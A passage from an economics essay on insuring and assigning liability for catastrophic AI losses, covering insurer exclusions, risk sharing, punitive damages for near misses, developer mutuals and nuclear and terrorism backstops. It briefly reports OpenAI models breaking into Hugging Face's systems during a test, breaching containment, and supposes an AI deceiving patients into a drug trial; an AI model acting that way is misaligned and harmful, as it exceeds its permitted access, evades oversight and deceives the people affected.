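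This time, insurers have begun to withdraw cover before a catastrophe rather than after one. A standard clause that excludes generative AI from general liability policies became available in January 2026. According to CSIS, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions during the year, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. The companies seeking exclusions include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion, so the filings show what insurers are allowed to exclude but not yet how much cover they have removed.

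Some exclusions are very broad. One insurer, W. R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover just because a claimant alleged that AI was involved. Policies without an exclusion can be unclear about whether they cover AI agents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during a test its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI software. Security chiefs who reviewed the incident advised companies to check how their policies define a "user". If the word covers only employees and contractors, an agent's actions may not be insured.

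A few specialists sell policies written for AI. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, offers up to $50 million. Either limit would cover most ordinary claims, but $50 million is only about 3% of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products. OpenAI and Anthropic have considered setting up captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their own parent. A captive can help its parent set money aside for losses, but the parent's shareholders still bear them.

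Insurers are excluding small, unrelated AI claims along with catastrophic ones. A claim over a refund policy that a chatbot invented, for example, has no effect on national wealth, so the scarcity of cover is not evidence that AI losses move with the economy. Cover is scarce for three different reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Cause | An AI loss it affects | What would make cover cheaper |
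|---|---|---|
| People are poorer when the loss arrives | A pandemic after an AI-assisted attack | A less likely or less damaging disaster; more investors would not help |
| Many policies pay at once | A faulty model update that costs thousands of firms $27 billion in total | More capital, including from bond investors |
| Nobody knows the odds | A new kind of claim, such as defamation by a chatbot | Records of incidents, tests of AI systems and settled law |

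Insurers' own statements mostly concern the last two. They worry that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims. According to CSIS, they also often cannot see which models a customer uses or how carefully it supervises them, and the riskiest customers have the most reason to buy insurance. Claims from the same basic fault, an AI system confidently stating something false, have ranged from a few hundred dollars to more than $100 million.

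A $27 billion loss would be a serious problem for insurers, but it is less than 0.1% of US output. A large developer's diversified shareholders could bear their share of the risk at a cost close to the expected loss, even if no insurer would. The developer's own value would back the claims, so nobody would need to keep billions of dollars idle in case of an accident. For losses of this size, expensive insurance is weak evidence against making developers bear them.

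Better information and more capital could increase the supply of cover quickly. Trout and colleagues forecast that businesses could buy cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if insurers share data on incidents, agree on safety standards and test their customers' systems. In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, more than 90% of business leaders wanted cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. AI insurance may also mature faster than cyber insurance, which took about twenty years, because insurers can test an AI system before it causes a loss instead of waiting for claims.

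But the forecast refers to policies for individual businesses, and the same report advises insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by a failure at the company supplying the model. A business in 2030 might therefore have billions of dollars of cover for its own agent's mistakes but none for a defect that hit all of the supplier's customers at once. Trout and colleagues expect private markets to cope with AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though with some strain. Above that, they expect governments to provide most of the money.

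## What remains of the case for making developers pay

A court can hold a developer liable for an economy-wide AI loss even if the developer is uninsured, so a shortage of insurance does not settle who should pay. The case for holding developers liable rests on two claims, which systematic risk affects very differently: that a developer's shareholders can absorb the loss more cheaply than the victims, and that a developer facing the bill will take more care.

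### Sharing an uneven loss

Most disasters hurt some people far more than others. Suppose an AI failure destroys 10% of total consumption, and the whole loss falls on one person in five, each of whom loses half. Nobody knows beforehand who the victims will be. With γ at 4, the certain loss x that people would consider equally bad solves

(1 − x)⁻³ = 0.8 × 1⁻³ + 0.2 × 0.5⁻³ = 2.4,

which comes to about 0.25. The failure is as bad as if everyone were certain to lose 25%. If people shared the loss perfectly, each would lose only 10%. Sharing removes the uneven part of the loss and leaves the common part, because moving money around cannot replace what the failure destroyed.

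Compensation can therefore be very valuable after an economy-wide loss, even if the developer can cover only part of the loss. Suppose 100 million people have $100,000 each, so that the failure costs $1 trillion. The developer can pay $200 billion, and everyone, including the victims, owns an equal stake in it. Each person loses $2,000 in share value, and each victim receives $10,000. The failure is then as bad as a sure loss of 19%. Paying a fifth of the damage provides about two-fifths of the benefit of perfect sharing, because the first dollars of compensation matter most to people who have lost half of what they had.

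In this example every victim is also a shareholder, but victims fund only a fifth of their own compensation and gain $8,000 each overall. The overlap would matter much more if the failure cost everyone exactly $10,000, because each person would then lose $2,000 in share value and get the same $2,000 back, less the lawyers' fees. So whether shareholders are better placed than victims depends less on how many of them there are than on how unevenly the harm falls.

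With ordinary injuries, too, people can end up paying for their own compensation. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that many victims already have health insurance or other cover. If developers must insure the same injuries again, customers pay for both policies, partly through higher prices. Franzoni (2026), in *Efficient liability law with costly insurance*, reports that administration takes 30% to 40% of the premium in most insurance markets, and finds it plausible that victims can insure more cheaply than injurers, contrary to what Justice Traynor assumed in the exploding-bottle case. These are good objections to using liability as insurance for routine injuries, but they are weaker where victims have no cover of their own, or never bought the developer's product and so never paid for the second policy.

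### How much shareholders should carry

In 1962 the economist Karl Borch worked out how a group of insurers should divide their combined losses. His rule applies to any group of risk-averse people. For any two members, the value of an extra dollar to one, relative to its value to the other, should be the same whatever happens. If an extra dollar were worth the same to Ann and Ben in ordinary years but twice as much to Ann as to Ben after a disaster, Ann could pay Ben a little in ordinary years in return for help after a disaster, and both would gain.

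Under this rule, what each person gives up depends on the total loss, not on whose property the disaster destroyed. People divide each extra dollar of loss in proportion to their risk tolerance, which is their wealth divided by γ. If a developer's shareholders own 30% of all wealth and are as risk-averse as everyone else, they should carry 30% of the loss. If their γ is 2 and everyone else's is 4, they should carry 46%. They should carry all of it only if they are risk-neutral, and people aren't risk-neutral when their other wealth is falling at the same time.

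The table applies this to a 1% chance of the $1 trillion loss, which has an expected cost of $10 billion. The table does not account for limited liability.

| Who bears the loss | Loss for each person who bears it | What people would pay to avoid the risk |
|---|---|---|
| One person in five, with nobody knowing who | $50,000 | $46.2 billion |
| Shareholders with 30% of all wealth | $33,333 | $23.4 billion |
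| Everyone equally | $10,000 | $12.4 billion |

Moving the whole loss from victims to shareholders halves the cost of bearing it, but sharing it among everyone would almost halve that cost again. For ordinary claims, departing from Borch's rule does very little harm. If the same 30 million shareholders faced a 1% chance of paying $1.5 billion, their total risk premium would be about $15,000 on an expected loss of $15 million. A court can safely make the developer pay such a claim in full.

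### When liability makes developers too cautious

Under strict liability, a company must pay for every accident it causes, so a risk-averse company may spend more on avoiding accidents than the accidents would cost society. Shavell (1982), in *On Liability and Insurance*, compared this rule with negligence, under which a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Both rules give the company a reason to be careful, but the remaining risk falls on the company under strict liability and on the victims under negligence, since a careful company then owes nothing. Without insurance, strict liability works better if the company is risk-neutral and the victims are risk-averse, and negligence works better if the reverse is true. If both are risk-averse, neither rule is ideal.

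Nell and Richter (2001), in *The design of liability rules for highly risky activities*, argue that strict liability allocates risk badly when one accident hurts many people, because it puts all the victims' losses on one payer. They find a negligence rule better when the victims are the injurer's customers, and reach no clear result when the victims are strangers. They also favour capping liability and excluding losses that nobody could have foreseen.

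Franzoni (2015) uses a simple approximation in *Liability law and uncertainty spreading* to show why correlation matters. Suppose n people each face the same chance of losing an amount ℓ, and the injurer and each victim are equally averse to a given risk.

- If the victims bear their own losses, each has a risk premium proportional to ℓ², so the total is proportional to nℓ².
- If one injurer bears all the losses and they are independent, the variances add up and the premium is again proportional to nℓ². The injurer and the victims bear the risk equally well.
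- If the losses all happen together, the injurer faces a single loss of nℓ. The premium is proportional to n²ℓ², which is n times as large.

Franzoni concludes that negligence is better than strict liability for correlated harms with many victims. American law roughly follows this pattern. Manufacturers are strictly liable for a flaw in a single item, such as a decomposed mouse in a bottle, but in practice courts apply something close to negligence to a defective design, which affects every item sold. A flaw in an AI model is more like a defective design, since every customer uses the same model.

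But a listed developer's shareholders divide its losses. With m shareholders, the premium falls to n²ℓ²/m, which is lower than the victims' total whenever there are more shareholders than victims. A company with 10 million shareholders can bear the losses of 10,000 victims at a very low premium, even if those losses all happen at once. In an economy-wide loss, there are at least as many victims as shareholders, so this advantage disappears.

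The earlier $10 billion claim illustrates how much excess caution could result. Suppose it compensates 100 million victims who each lose $100, and the developer has one million shareholders with $100,000 each. To remove the 1% risk, the victims would together pay $100.2 million and the shareholders $124 million, so the developer might spend up to $24 million too much on precautions. If the same event also leaves everyone a fifth poorer, the victims would pay $241 million and the shareholders $314 million, so the excess could reach $73 million. But most of the increase in the developer's caution is justified, because the harm costs society more when everyone is poorer.

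### Why prevention is worth more

The argument that liability makes developers more careful depends on developers being able to reduce the risk, not on shareholders being diversified. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, cites several economic analyses in which developers tend to be the least-cost avoiders. A business that uses a model can also prevent some accidents, but fewer as the model acts more independently and the developer's knowledge advantage grows.

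Several companies may share responsibility when one builds a model, another adapts it and a third sells the product. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, says in the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024) that victims might be able to sue all three. In most US states, he says, they can collect the full damages from any company found liable, which can then recover part of the money from the others. This gives victims a reason to pursue the richest company even if another could have prevented the accident more cheaply.

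Preventing an economy-wide loss is worth more than the expected damage, because prevention is the only way to avoid the part of the loss that is common to everyone. *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2000) describes an ideal outcome in which victims and injurers are both fully protected against financial risk. That is impossible when the whole economy has become poorer. Prevention is more valuable in a society with poor arrangements for compensation. In the table above, removing the 1% chance of a $1 trillion loss is worth $12.4 billion if people would share the loss equally and $46.2 billion if the victims would bear it alone.

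Courts usually judge carelessness by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent, a test associated with the American judge Learned Hand. Franzoni argues that courts should replace expected harm with what people would pay to avoid the harm. In his example, someone with an income of $70,000 has a 1% chance of losing $50,000. The expected loss is $500, but removing the risk is worth $583 to a person with a γ of 0.3. It would be worth about $1,130 at a γ of 1.4, the figure that US regulators use, and about $7,700 at 4. If the victim can buy insurance, the court does not need to know γ, because the price of the insurance gives the value of a little more safety, but no such price exists for an economy-wide AI loss.

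### Whether damages should include the risk premium

An economy-wide loss costs society more than its expected value, and the difference is the risk premium. Courts would usually count this premium twice if they added it to damages that developers pay in full at the time of the disaster.

In the earlier example, a $10 billion claim arrives when everyone is a fifth poorer, and society would pay $241 million to avoid the harm. If the developer has 100 million shareholders, they would pay the same amount to avoid the damages, because they would lose the money when it was worth most to them. Ordinary damages therefore give managers who serve these shareholders the right incentive. If the court raised the award to $24.1 billion to include the premium, the shareholders would pay about $580 million to avoid the risk, and the developer would be far too cautious.

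This reasoning fails if the shareholders remain rich while the victims become poor. The shareholders would then treat the claim as costing about $100 million, and ordinary damages would be too low. It also fails if managers look only at expected damages and ignore when they fall due.

The premium does belong in any payment that a developer makes before a disaster. A dollar paid in an ordinary year has its ordinary value, so the charge for creating the $10 billion risk should be $241 million, not $100 million. The premium also belongs in the standard of care, because developers pay for precautions in ordinary years too. A developer could reasonably refuse to spend $200 million on removing this risk under Hand's test with expected losses, but refusing would be negligent if the test included the premium.

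### Developers that cannot pay

All of this assumes the developer can pay. *The judgment proof problem* (Shavell, 1986) describes an injurer with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. If this person bought full liability insurance, seven-tenths of the premium would cover damages they could never have paid, so even a cautious person may sensibly decline it. The same proportions hold for a company worth $300 billion that might cause $1 trillion of harm.

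Limited assets reduce some incentives and remove others. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing a disaster.

- If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, halving its probability saves society $5 billion in expected losses. The shareholders gain only $2.5 billion, because they could never lose more than the $500 billion.
- If the disaster would cost $5 trillion, reducing that to $1 trillion saves society $40 billion. The shareholders gain nothing, because the company fails either way.

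Weil argues in a Noema essay that if an AI system killed a million people and the damages would bankrupt the company, the company has no financial reason to care whether the disaster could be worse.

When a disaster also destroys most of the developer's value, the deterrent comes mainly from that loss rather than from liability. If a company is worth $500 billion and the disaster wipes out $450 billion of that before anyone sues, a court can take only the remaining $50 billion. The shareholders lose everything, but they would have lost nine-tenths of it without any liability.

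How much this matters for AI is disputed. In the December 2025 analysis described earlier, Trout tested developers against a $20 billion liability because that seemed to be the most that any company could insure commercially. Trout concluded that inability to pay was not the industry's main problem, and was surprised, having previously thought it was. Trout guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents.

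Trout finds other, stronger reasons why developers take too little care. Developers are racing for market share, and falling behind a competitor seems a more immediate danger than a rare catastrophe. Safety research is expensive, and rivals can copy the results. One company's accident can damage the whole industry's reputation, but that company bears only part of the harm. The founders of the biggest companies may also be those who most underestimate the danger. In a survey Trout cites, about 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

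These are good reasons to doubt that money alone will make developers careful. But a $20 billion test shows only whether developers can pay for losses that insurers might otherwise cover. A loss of several trillion dollars would exceed the value of almost any developer, and for losses of that size the incentive problem is as serious as Trout first thought.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes collecting part of the cost of AI catastrophes from developers before they happen. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger disaster that the developer risked. Weil would also have courts impose strict liability for training and deploying dangerous systems, as the law does for blasting with dynamite.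 Otherwise victims would have to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer had failed to take, and under current law declining to build the system does not count as one. Weil's *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* adds that even a perfectly applied negligence rule allows too much risky activity, because careful companies do not pay for the harm they still cause.

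The punitive award to one victim would be

N × (victim's harm ÷ total expected compensable harm) × (E ÷ average E).

N is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to compensate, judged by what the developer should have known when it trained or released the system. E measures how much precautions against this kind of accident would also reduce the risk of those disasters. It is 1 if precautions that halve the risk of the accident would also halve the risk of disaster, and close to 0 if they would barely affect the risk of disaster.

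In the interview, Weil imagines a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of wiping out humanity. At $10 million per life, a million deaths would cost $10 trillion, so the 1 in 10,000 risk would add $1 billion to N. The risk of killing all eight billion people would add $80 billion.

Suppose courts expect the system to cause $100 million of ordinary harm. Half comes from deceiving people, for example by tricking patients into joining a risky drug trial, and has an E of 0.9. The other half comes from simple mistakes and has an E of 0.1, so the average E is 0.5. Two victims have each suffered $10 million of harm.

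| What N includes | Punitive damages for deception | Punitive damages for a simple mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The risk to a million people | $180 million | $20 million |
| That risk and extinction | $14.6 billion | $1.6 billion |

Punitive damages across all the expected victims add up to N, so the developer expects to pay for the whole risk it creates. It saves much more by preventing deception than by preventing simple mistakes. The developer pays these awards in ordinary years, so N should also include the risk premium. The example omits this premium, although an economy-wide disaster that people survived would cost more than its expected damage.

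The awards depend mostly on the one-in-a-million chance of extinction, which nobody can measure. If a jury thought the chance was one in ten million, the $14.6 billion award would fall to $1.6 billion. Weil accepts that juries will make mistakes, but thinks the incentive will be about right as long as the mistakes don't lean consistently one way. That is true only if the developer can pay the awards in full. Suppose a developer has $100 billion, and half of juries would award nothing while the other half would award $160 billion. The average award is $80 billion, but the average payment is only $50 billion.

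The proposal also depends on smaller accidents happening. If the chance of an accident that leads to a lawsuit is only one in ten, the award would have to be ten times N, or $810 billion, for the developer's expected liability to equal N. Few companies could pay that. Weil concedes in replies to readers of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that the scheme would work poorly if developers expected few of these smaller accidents. Weil also concedes that a developer might learn to prevent them without making catastrophe much less likely. Giving heavy weight to E is meant to discourage this, but it requires courts to tell which precautions prevent only the smaller accidents.

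In the 2024 paper on uninsurable risks, Trout raises four objections:

- **The law would have to change a great deal.** Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and no court has based them on harm that did not happen. Very large awards might also violate the constitutional guarantee of due process. Weil agrees that legislation is a more likely route than the courts, but legislation cannot remove a constitutional limit. In the example, the $14.6 billion award is 1,460 times the victim's actual loss.
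- **Suitable accidents may be hard to find.** This objection has become weaker. After the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's models, Weil noted that the failures behind it, weakened safeguards and breached containment, were ones that a much worse accident would also involve.
- **Courts' estimates would be inconsistent and would miss information that others have.** Juries already put figures on pain and suffering, but they have seen many injured people and no AI catastrophes.
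- **Developers would receive an indirect and noisy signal.** They might get more for their money from good lawyers than from safety research.

The last two objections are the most serious, because better legislation would not resolve them. Trout would prefer that developers pay the government a fee in advance.

### What Weil proposes now

Weil now gives insurance a larger role. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) criticises a group of bills that would let developers choose and pay the private organisations that certify their safety. Weil compares these organisations to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had a reason to be lenient with the companies that hired them. Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance and have insurers assess their safety, because an insurer loses its own money if it misjudges a developer.

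Insurance can lead developers to take precautions only if they are liable in the first place. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a state report about AI policy, Weil and Arnold (2025) object to the report's suggestion that insurance alone would make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause. An insurer has no reason to demand precautions against harm it will never have to pay for.

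Weil also recognises that a large enough catastrophe would leave an insurer unable to pay all the claims, so its premium will not reflect the risk of losses beyond that point. For the largest losses, the 2026 essay still proposes punitive damages for near misses and adds shared residual liability. Frontier developers would jointly pay for catastrophic harm beyond what the responsible company could afford (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025), so each would have a financial reason to watch the others.

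Sharing liability in this way increases the money available, but by less than the companies' value before the disaster suggests. Suppose five developers are each worth $500 billion. Together they could pay $2.5 trillion in ordinary times. If the disaster destroys 90% of the responsible company's value and half of everyone else's, only $1.05 trillion remains. Each company still has an incentive to monitor its competitors, because shared liability could take the $250 billion that a competitor's disaster would have left it.

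### An insurer that developers own

Trout also wants compulsory insurance, but from a mutual, a single insurer that the developers would own together. The proposed rule would apply only to the few frontier developers and only to named catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover, with no exclusions for failures of critical infrastructure or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. Developers could not satisfy the rule by insuring themselves through a subsidiary, because a subsidiary would have no more reason than its parent to demand safety.

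Trout expects that ordinary insurers would offer a few hundred million dollars of this cover for 6% to 10% of the limit each year, but would not supply much more than $500 million. The government would then encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make the insurance industry create a joint insurer if the developers did not. At 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

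The nuclear industry is the main precedent. American nuclear companies own a mutual whose members must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the government regulator, and this helped to remove the chief executive. Trout argues that mutuals generally prevent losses better than insurers with outside investors, because members gain directly from safety and understand one another's work.

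Weil expects competing insurers to price risk accurately, because one that charges too little will lose money. Trout worries instead that competitors would underprice catastrophes to win customers and spend too little on safety research that helps everyone. Trout has the stronger argument for rare catastrophes, since an insurer could charge too little for decades before a claim exposed the mistake.

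The mutual would be a weak way to share losses, though. Five members with $2 billion of cover each would pay a total of $1 billion a year at the 10% rate. If one attack affected all five models, the mutual could owe $10 billion, or ten years' premiums, and even paying that in full would cover only 1% of a $1 trillion loss. Its main value would be in prevention, which is how Trout justifies it, deliberately setting aside the benefits of spreading risk. For that purpose, the cover has to be large enough to make the insurer inspect its members seriously, but it does not have to match the worst disaster.

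Ownership by developers could also give a mutual a reason to keep safety standards low. Under negligence, courts often judge a company by the normal practice in its industry. A mutual that covered every leading developer could reduce claims by keeping that practice undemanding, and it might avoid safety research that would raise the standard for all its members. Trout therefore prefers to combine the mutual with strict liability, under which it would have to pay for an accident even if the careless practice that caused it was common.

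In the 2024 paper on nuclear power, Trout also favoured limiting developers' liability, perhaps to around $200 billion. On this view, a higher limit would make developers do less without making them more careful. But if an activity could cause trillions of dollars of damage that nobody can insure, doing less of it may be the right response, and a cap weakens developers' incentive to do less.

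## What the state can add

If a government pays for an economy-wide AI loss, the money comes from taxpayers, who are mostly the same people as the victims and the developer's shareholders. Arrow and Lind's argument that a government can ignore risk therefore fails here, as it does for the shareholders. But a government has powers that investors and insurers lack. It can cut its own spending after a disaster, borrow against the taxes of future generations, and pay large claims without keeping capital idle. It can also require every developer to join a scheme and pay for the risk in advance.

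### Shifting money from public services to households

*A General Rationale for a Governmental Role* (Shavell, 2014) shows how a government can help even when private markets share risk perfectly. The model has n people with the same tastes and starting wealth y₀. Each victim of an accident loses h, and nobody knows in advance how many victims, m, there will be. Each person's welfare is u(y) + v(z), where y is private wealth and z is the amount of a public good that everyone enjoys at once, such as parks or national defence. An extra dollar of either is worth less the more of it people already have. The government sets a tax of t per person before the accidents happen, so z = nt.

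1. People sign a contract to share their losses. The best contract leaves everyone equally well off, so each victim receives (1 − m/n)h and everyone else pays (m/n)h.
2. If one disaster hits everybody, m equals n and each victim receives nothing, because there is nobody left to pay.
3. The best fixed tax makes a dollar of private wealth worth as much, on average, as a dollar of public spending: E[u′(y₀ − t − (m/n)h)] = n × v′(nt). The n on the right is there because everyone benefits from the same public dollar.
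4. The two sides are equal only on average. When m is high, people are poor and u′(y₀ − t − (m/n)h) is larger than n × v′(nt). They would then gain if the government spent less on public goods and gave them the money.

Ideally, the government would adjust public spending so that u′(y) = n × v′(z) for any number of accidents. Private consumption and public spending would then both fall as losses rose. A government that provided no public goods would have nothing to cut, and the private contract would already be the best arrangement available.

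Suppose each person has $100,000, consumes $80,000 and pays $20,000 for public goods. A disaster then costs each person $20,000. If the government leaves its budget alone, private consumption falls by 25%, and with γ at 4 a dollar is worth 3.2 times as much as usual. If the government cuts its budget by a fifth and returns $4,000 to each person, private consumption falls by only 20%, and a dollar is worth 2.4 times as much as usual. Shareholders with a 1% chance of owing $10 billion in that disaster would pay $241 million to escape the claim, compared with $309 million without the budget cut.

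The benefit of cutting the public budget is smaller when measured against the whole disaster. If utility from public spending has the same curvature as utility from private consumption, the disaster is as bad as losing 20% of everything if the state cuts its budget, compared with 21.9% if the budget stays fixed.

Shavell also assumes that a disaster does not change the value of public goods. After an AI-assisted pandemic, people might need hospitals and police more than usual, and the government should then spend more on them. The model leaves out moral hazard, people's tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay.

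The government can deliver the help as grants to victims, as a top-up to private payouts or as a tax cut. All three can produce the best outcome in the model, but grants displace some private compensation. If half the population are victims, a $1,000 grant to each victim reduces what each receives from the private contract by $500, which the other half keeps.

Subsidising insurance premiums in advance doesn't help in this model, because the subsidy costs the same whether or not a disaster follows. Shavell gives the California Earthquake Authority as an example. Its tax exemption makes its premiums cheaper, but it cannot draw on state funds after a large earthquake. By the same reasoning, a yearly subsidy for AI insurance might help businesses buy cover, but it would not provide public money after an economy-wide loss.

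### Borrowing from later years

Governments usually borrow after a disaster. The economists Roger Gordon and Hal Varian gave a theoretical reason for this in 1988. People alive today cannot sign a contract with people who have not been born, so markets cannot share a loss between them. A government can spread the loss across generations by borrowing now and taxing later generations to repay the debt.

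The benefit can be large for a temporary loss. Suppose a disaster cuts people's consumption by a fifth for one year. If γ is 4 and we ignore interest and growth, bearing the whole loss in that year is as bad as giving up 1.04% of consumption every year for 30 years. Spreading the same loss evenly over the 30 years reduces consumption by only 0.67% a year.

Someone still has to supply the goods that people buy with borrowed money. A government can borrow from abroad if a disaster strikes only its own country, but if the disaster is worldwide, the extra consumption has to come from people who still have something to lend, or from investing less, which leaves later generations with fewer factories and power stations.

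Borrowing also helps much less if the damage is permanent. If output falls by a fifth and never recovers, later taxpayers will be as poor as today's, so moving the cost to them saves nothing. The government would have a smaller tax base for repaying the debt, and lenders would probably charge it higher interest.

A fall in AI share prices or a long outage might reduce consumption for a few years, and public debt could smooth that quite well. Debt would help less after a pandemic that killed a large part of the workforce, because the damage would last. If AI later made people much richer, borrowing would again look attractive, since someone whose consumption doubles values an extra dollar a sixteenth as much. But interest rates would probably also be high then.

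### What a public guarantee costs

A backstop is a government promise to pay losses above what private parties can cover. The government can underestimate the cost of this promise if it counts only its expected payments. Under US budget rules, it discounts expected losses on most federal loan guarantees at the interest rate on government debt. The economist Deborah Lucas has argued that the estimate should also include a charge for market risk, because borrowers tend to default in recessions and taxpayers bear the losses much as shareholders would.

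For example, taxpayers who expected to be a fifth poorer when the $10 billion claim came due would pay $241 million to avoid the liability. A government that promised to pay the claim and charged the developer only the expected cost of $100 million would therefore be giving a subsidy worth $141 million.

Private premiums can be higher than what a government should charge, however. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms that all fail together and leave everyone a fifth poorer, $47 million of the insurer's $71 million premium was the cost of keeping capital ready. A government can raise taxes or borrow after the disaster, so it does not need to hold idle capital. It could charge $24 million without subsidising anyone. Even if every dollar of tax wastes another 25 cents by discouraging work and investment, the right charge is only about $30 million.

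This saving is the best economic argument for a public backstop. It does not justify providing the backstop free of charge, because taxpayers would still bear losses that tend to come when their wealth has already fallen.

### The nuclear backstop

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the main American precedent. Private insurers would not cover the new nuclear industry on their own, so Congress created a system with three layers:

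- Private insurers cover the first $500 million or so of harm from an accident.
- Nuclear companies collectively pay for the next layer, which Trout and colleagues put at about $13 billion. Each company contributes only after an accident has used up the first layer. An inflation adjustment in 2023 raised the maximum to about $158 million per reactor, so the layer is now closer to $15 billion.
- Above that, the cost falls to the government. The law caps the companies' liability and commits Congress to consider further compensation, but it does not promise victims a fixed amount.

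A reactor's owner pays no more than about $25 million of its contribution a year, so the second layer would take more than six years to collect. This spreads the cost over time, as public debt does, but somebody has to lend the money if victims need it sooner.

The second layer gives companies a reason to watch one another, since each pays for its competitors' accidents. It gives them less direct reason to be careful themselves. With about 95 reactors in the scheme, the owner of the one that failed would pay only about 1% of the second layer, although it would also lose the plant. Inspections by insurers and by the industry's own safety institute probably matter more for safety than this payment does.

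The government has also charged nuclear operators fees for its own indemnity, a promise to cover their liability. Trout criticises the government for setting each fee by multiplying the plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate. A company could lower its fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more safely.

According to Trout and colleagues, the system has earned the government a modest net revenue. That is encouraging, but net revenue from covering rare disasters doesn't show that the fees were high enough.

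The second layer would be less reliable for AI. After a nuclear accident, the operators of most other reactors could probably keep selling electricity and pay what they owed, whereas an AI catastrophe could weaken every developer at once, as with Weil's shared liability. There are also far fewer frontier developers than reactors to share the cost.

### The terrorism insurance programme

The US government created its terrorism programme in 2002, after insurers had withdrawn cover following the September 11 attacks. Hemenway (2026), in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, describes it as a form of public reinsurance. Insurers have to offer terrorism cover to businesses, and the government shares the losses if an attack is large enough. Under the current rules:

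1. The Treasury secretary certifies that an event was an act of terrorism.
2. Insured losses across the industry must exceed $200 million before any federal money is available.
3. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of the premiums it earned the previous year in the covered lines of business.
4. The government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible. Insured losses above $100 billion a year fall outside the programme.

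An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and $1.2 billion of claims would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the rest, or $400 million in total. The government would pay $800 million.

The government charges insurers nothing in advance but may recover its payments afterwards, a process called recoupment. It must do so if the industry's own share of the losses is below a set amount, which was $37.5 billion in 2019 and has since risen to more than $40 billion. If an attack caused $30 billion of insured losses, of which insurers paid $14 billion and the government $16 billion, the government would have to collect 140% of its payment, or $22.4 billion, through surcharges on commercial insurance policies. It would then be acting mainly as a lender. If insurers had paid more than the set amount, the government could choose to recover none of its share.

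Recoupment does more to protect taxpayers than to encourage care, because a company that neglected its security pays the same percentage surcharge as one that did not. The deductible and the 20% share give insurers a reason to price the risk, but insurers bear little of the very largest losses. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has led to moral hazard.

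No event has ever triggered the programme, but its promise still has a value, as Lucas's argument implies, because insurers would have to pay a private company to make the same promise. Hemenway quotes an insurance trade association as saying that the programme has operated at "virtually no cost to taxpayers", which is true of the money spent so far but leaves out the value of the promise.

The programme will expire at the end of 2027 unless Congress renews it. The House passed an extension in June 2026 and the Senate passed its own on September 28. Both would last seven years but differ on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). The Senate's bill as introduced, the *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026*, would also change the timing of mandatory recoupment.

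The programme can cover a cyberattack if the Treasury secretary certifies it as terrorism, so it might already cover some attacks that use AI. It would not cover losses from a faulty model update that nobody intended to cause harm.

### Capped liability and compulsory cover

Trout's 2024 paper on nuclear power proposes a similar system for AI. It would apply to "critical AI occurrences", events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, the use of biological or other weapons, or damage to critical infrastructure. For these events, Trout would make the developer's liability strict, exclusive and limited.

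Under exclusive liability, victims can sue only the developer, even if the business using the model was also careless. Insurers would not need to cover several companies for the same accident, so more of their capital would be available to insure the developer. But businesses would have less reason to use models carefully. A developer could restore some of this incentive through contracts that let it reclaim money from careless customers. Trout and colleagues say exclusive liability usually permits such contracts.

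The limit on liability is harder to justify. Trout argues that a company can never pay more than it owns, so a cap need not weaken its incentives if lawmakers set it well above that amount and make the company buy insurance. This works for a start-up worth $20 billion but not for Alphabet, which is worth trillions of dollars and would gain real protection from the cap of around $200 billion that Trout mentions.

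A developer also could not buy anything like $200 billion of insurance. In a later proposal for a mutual insurer, Trout assumes that ordinary insurers would offer each developer little more than $500 million of coverage against catastrophes. Compulsory insurance would therefore cover only the first small part of the losses from a catastrophe, and the developer would have to cover the rest, up to the cap, from its own assets.

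The insurance could still make developers safer. A compulsory premium would make those that underestimate the danger pay now for a risk they might otherwise ignore. Insurers would also have good reason to study the danger, because they would have no long record of claims to base prices on. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear operators' liability to the public, sends specialised engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations with the operators. It can be demanding because operators must have the insurance and cannot easily buy it elsewhere.

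### A fee set by surveying experts

For losses too large to insure, Trout proposes that developers pay the government a fee each time they train a large model. In return, the government would indemnify them against certain disasters. A government agency would estimate how much harm each disaster would do, and experts, including the developers, would estimate the probabilities in a regular survey.

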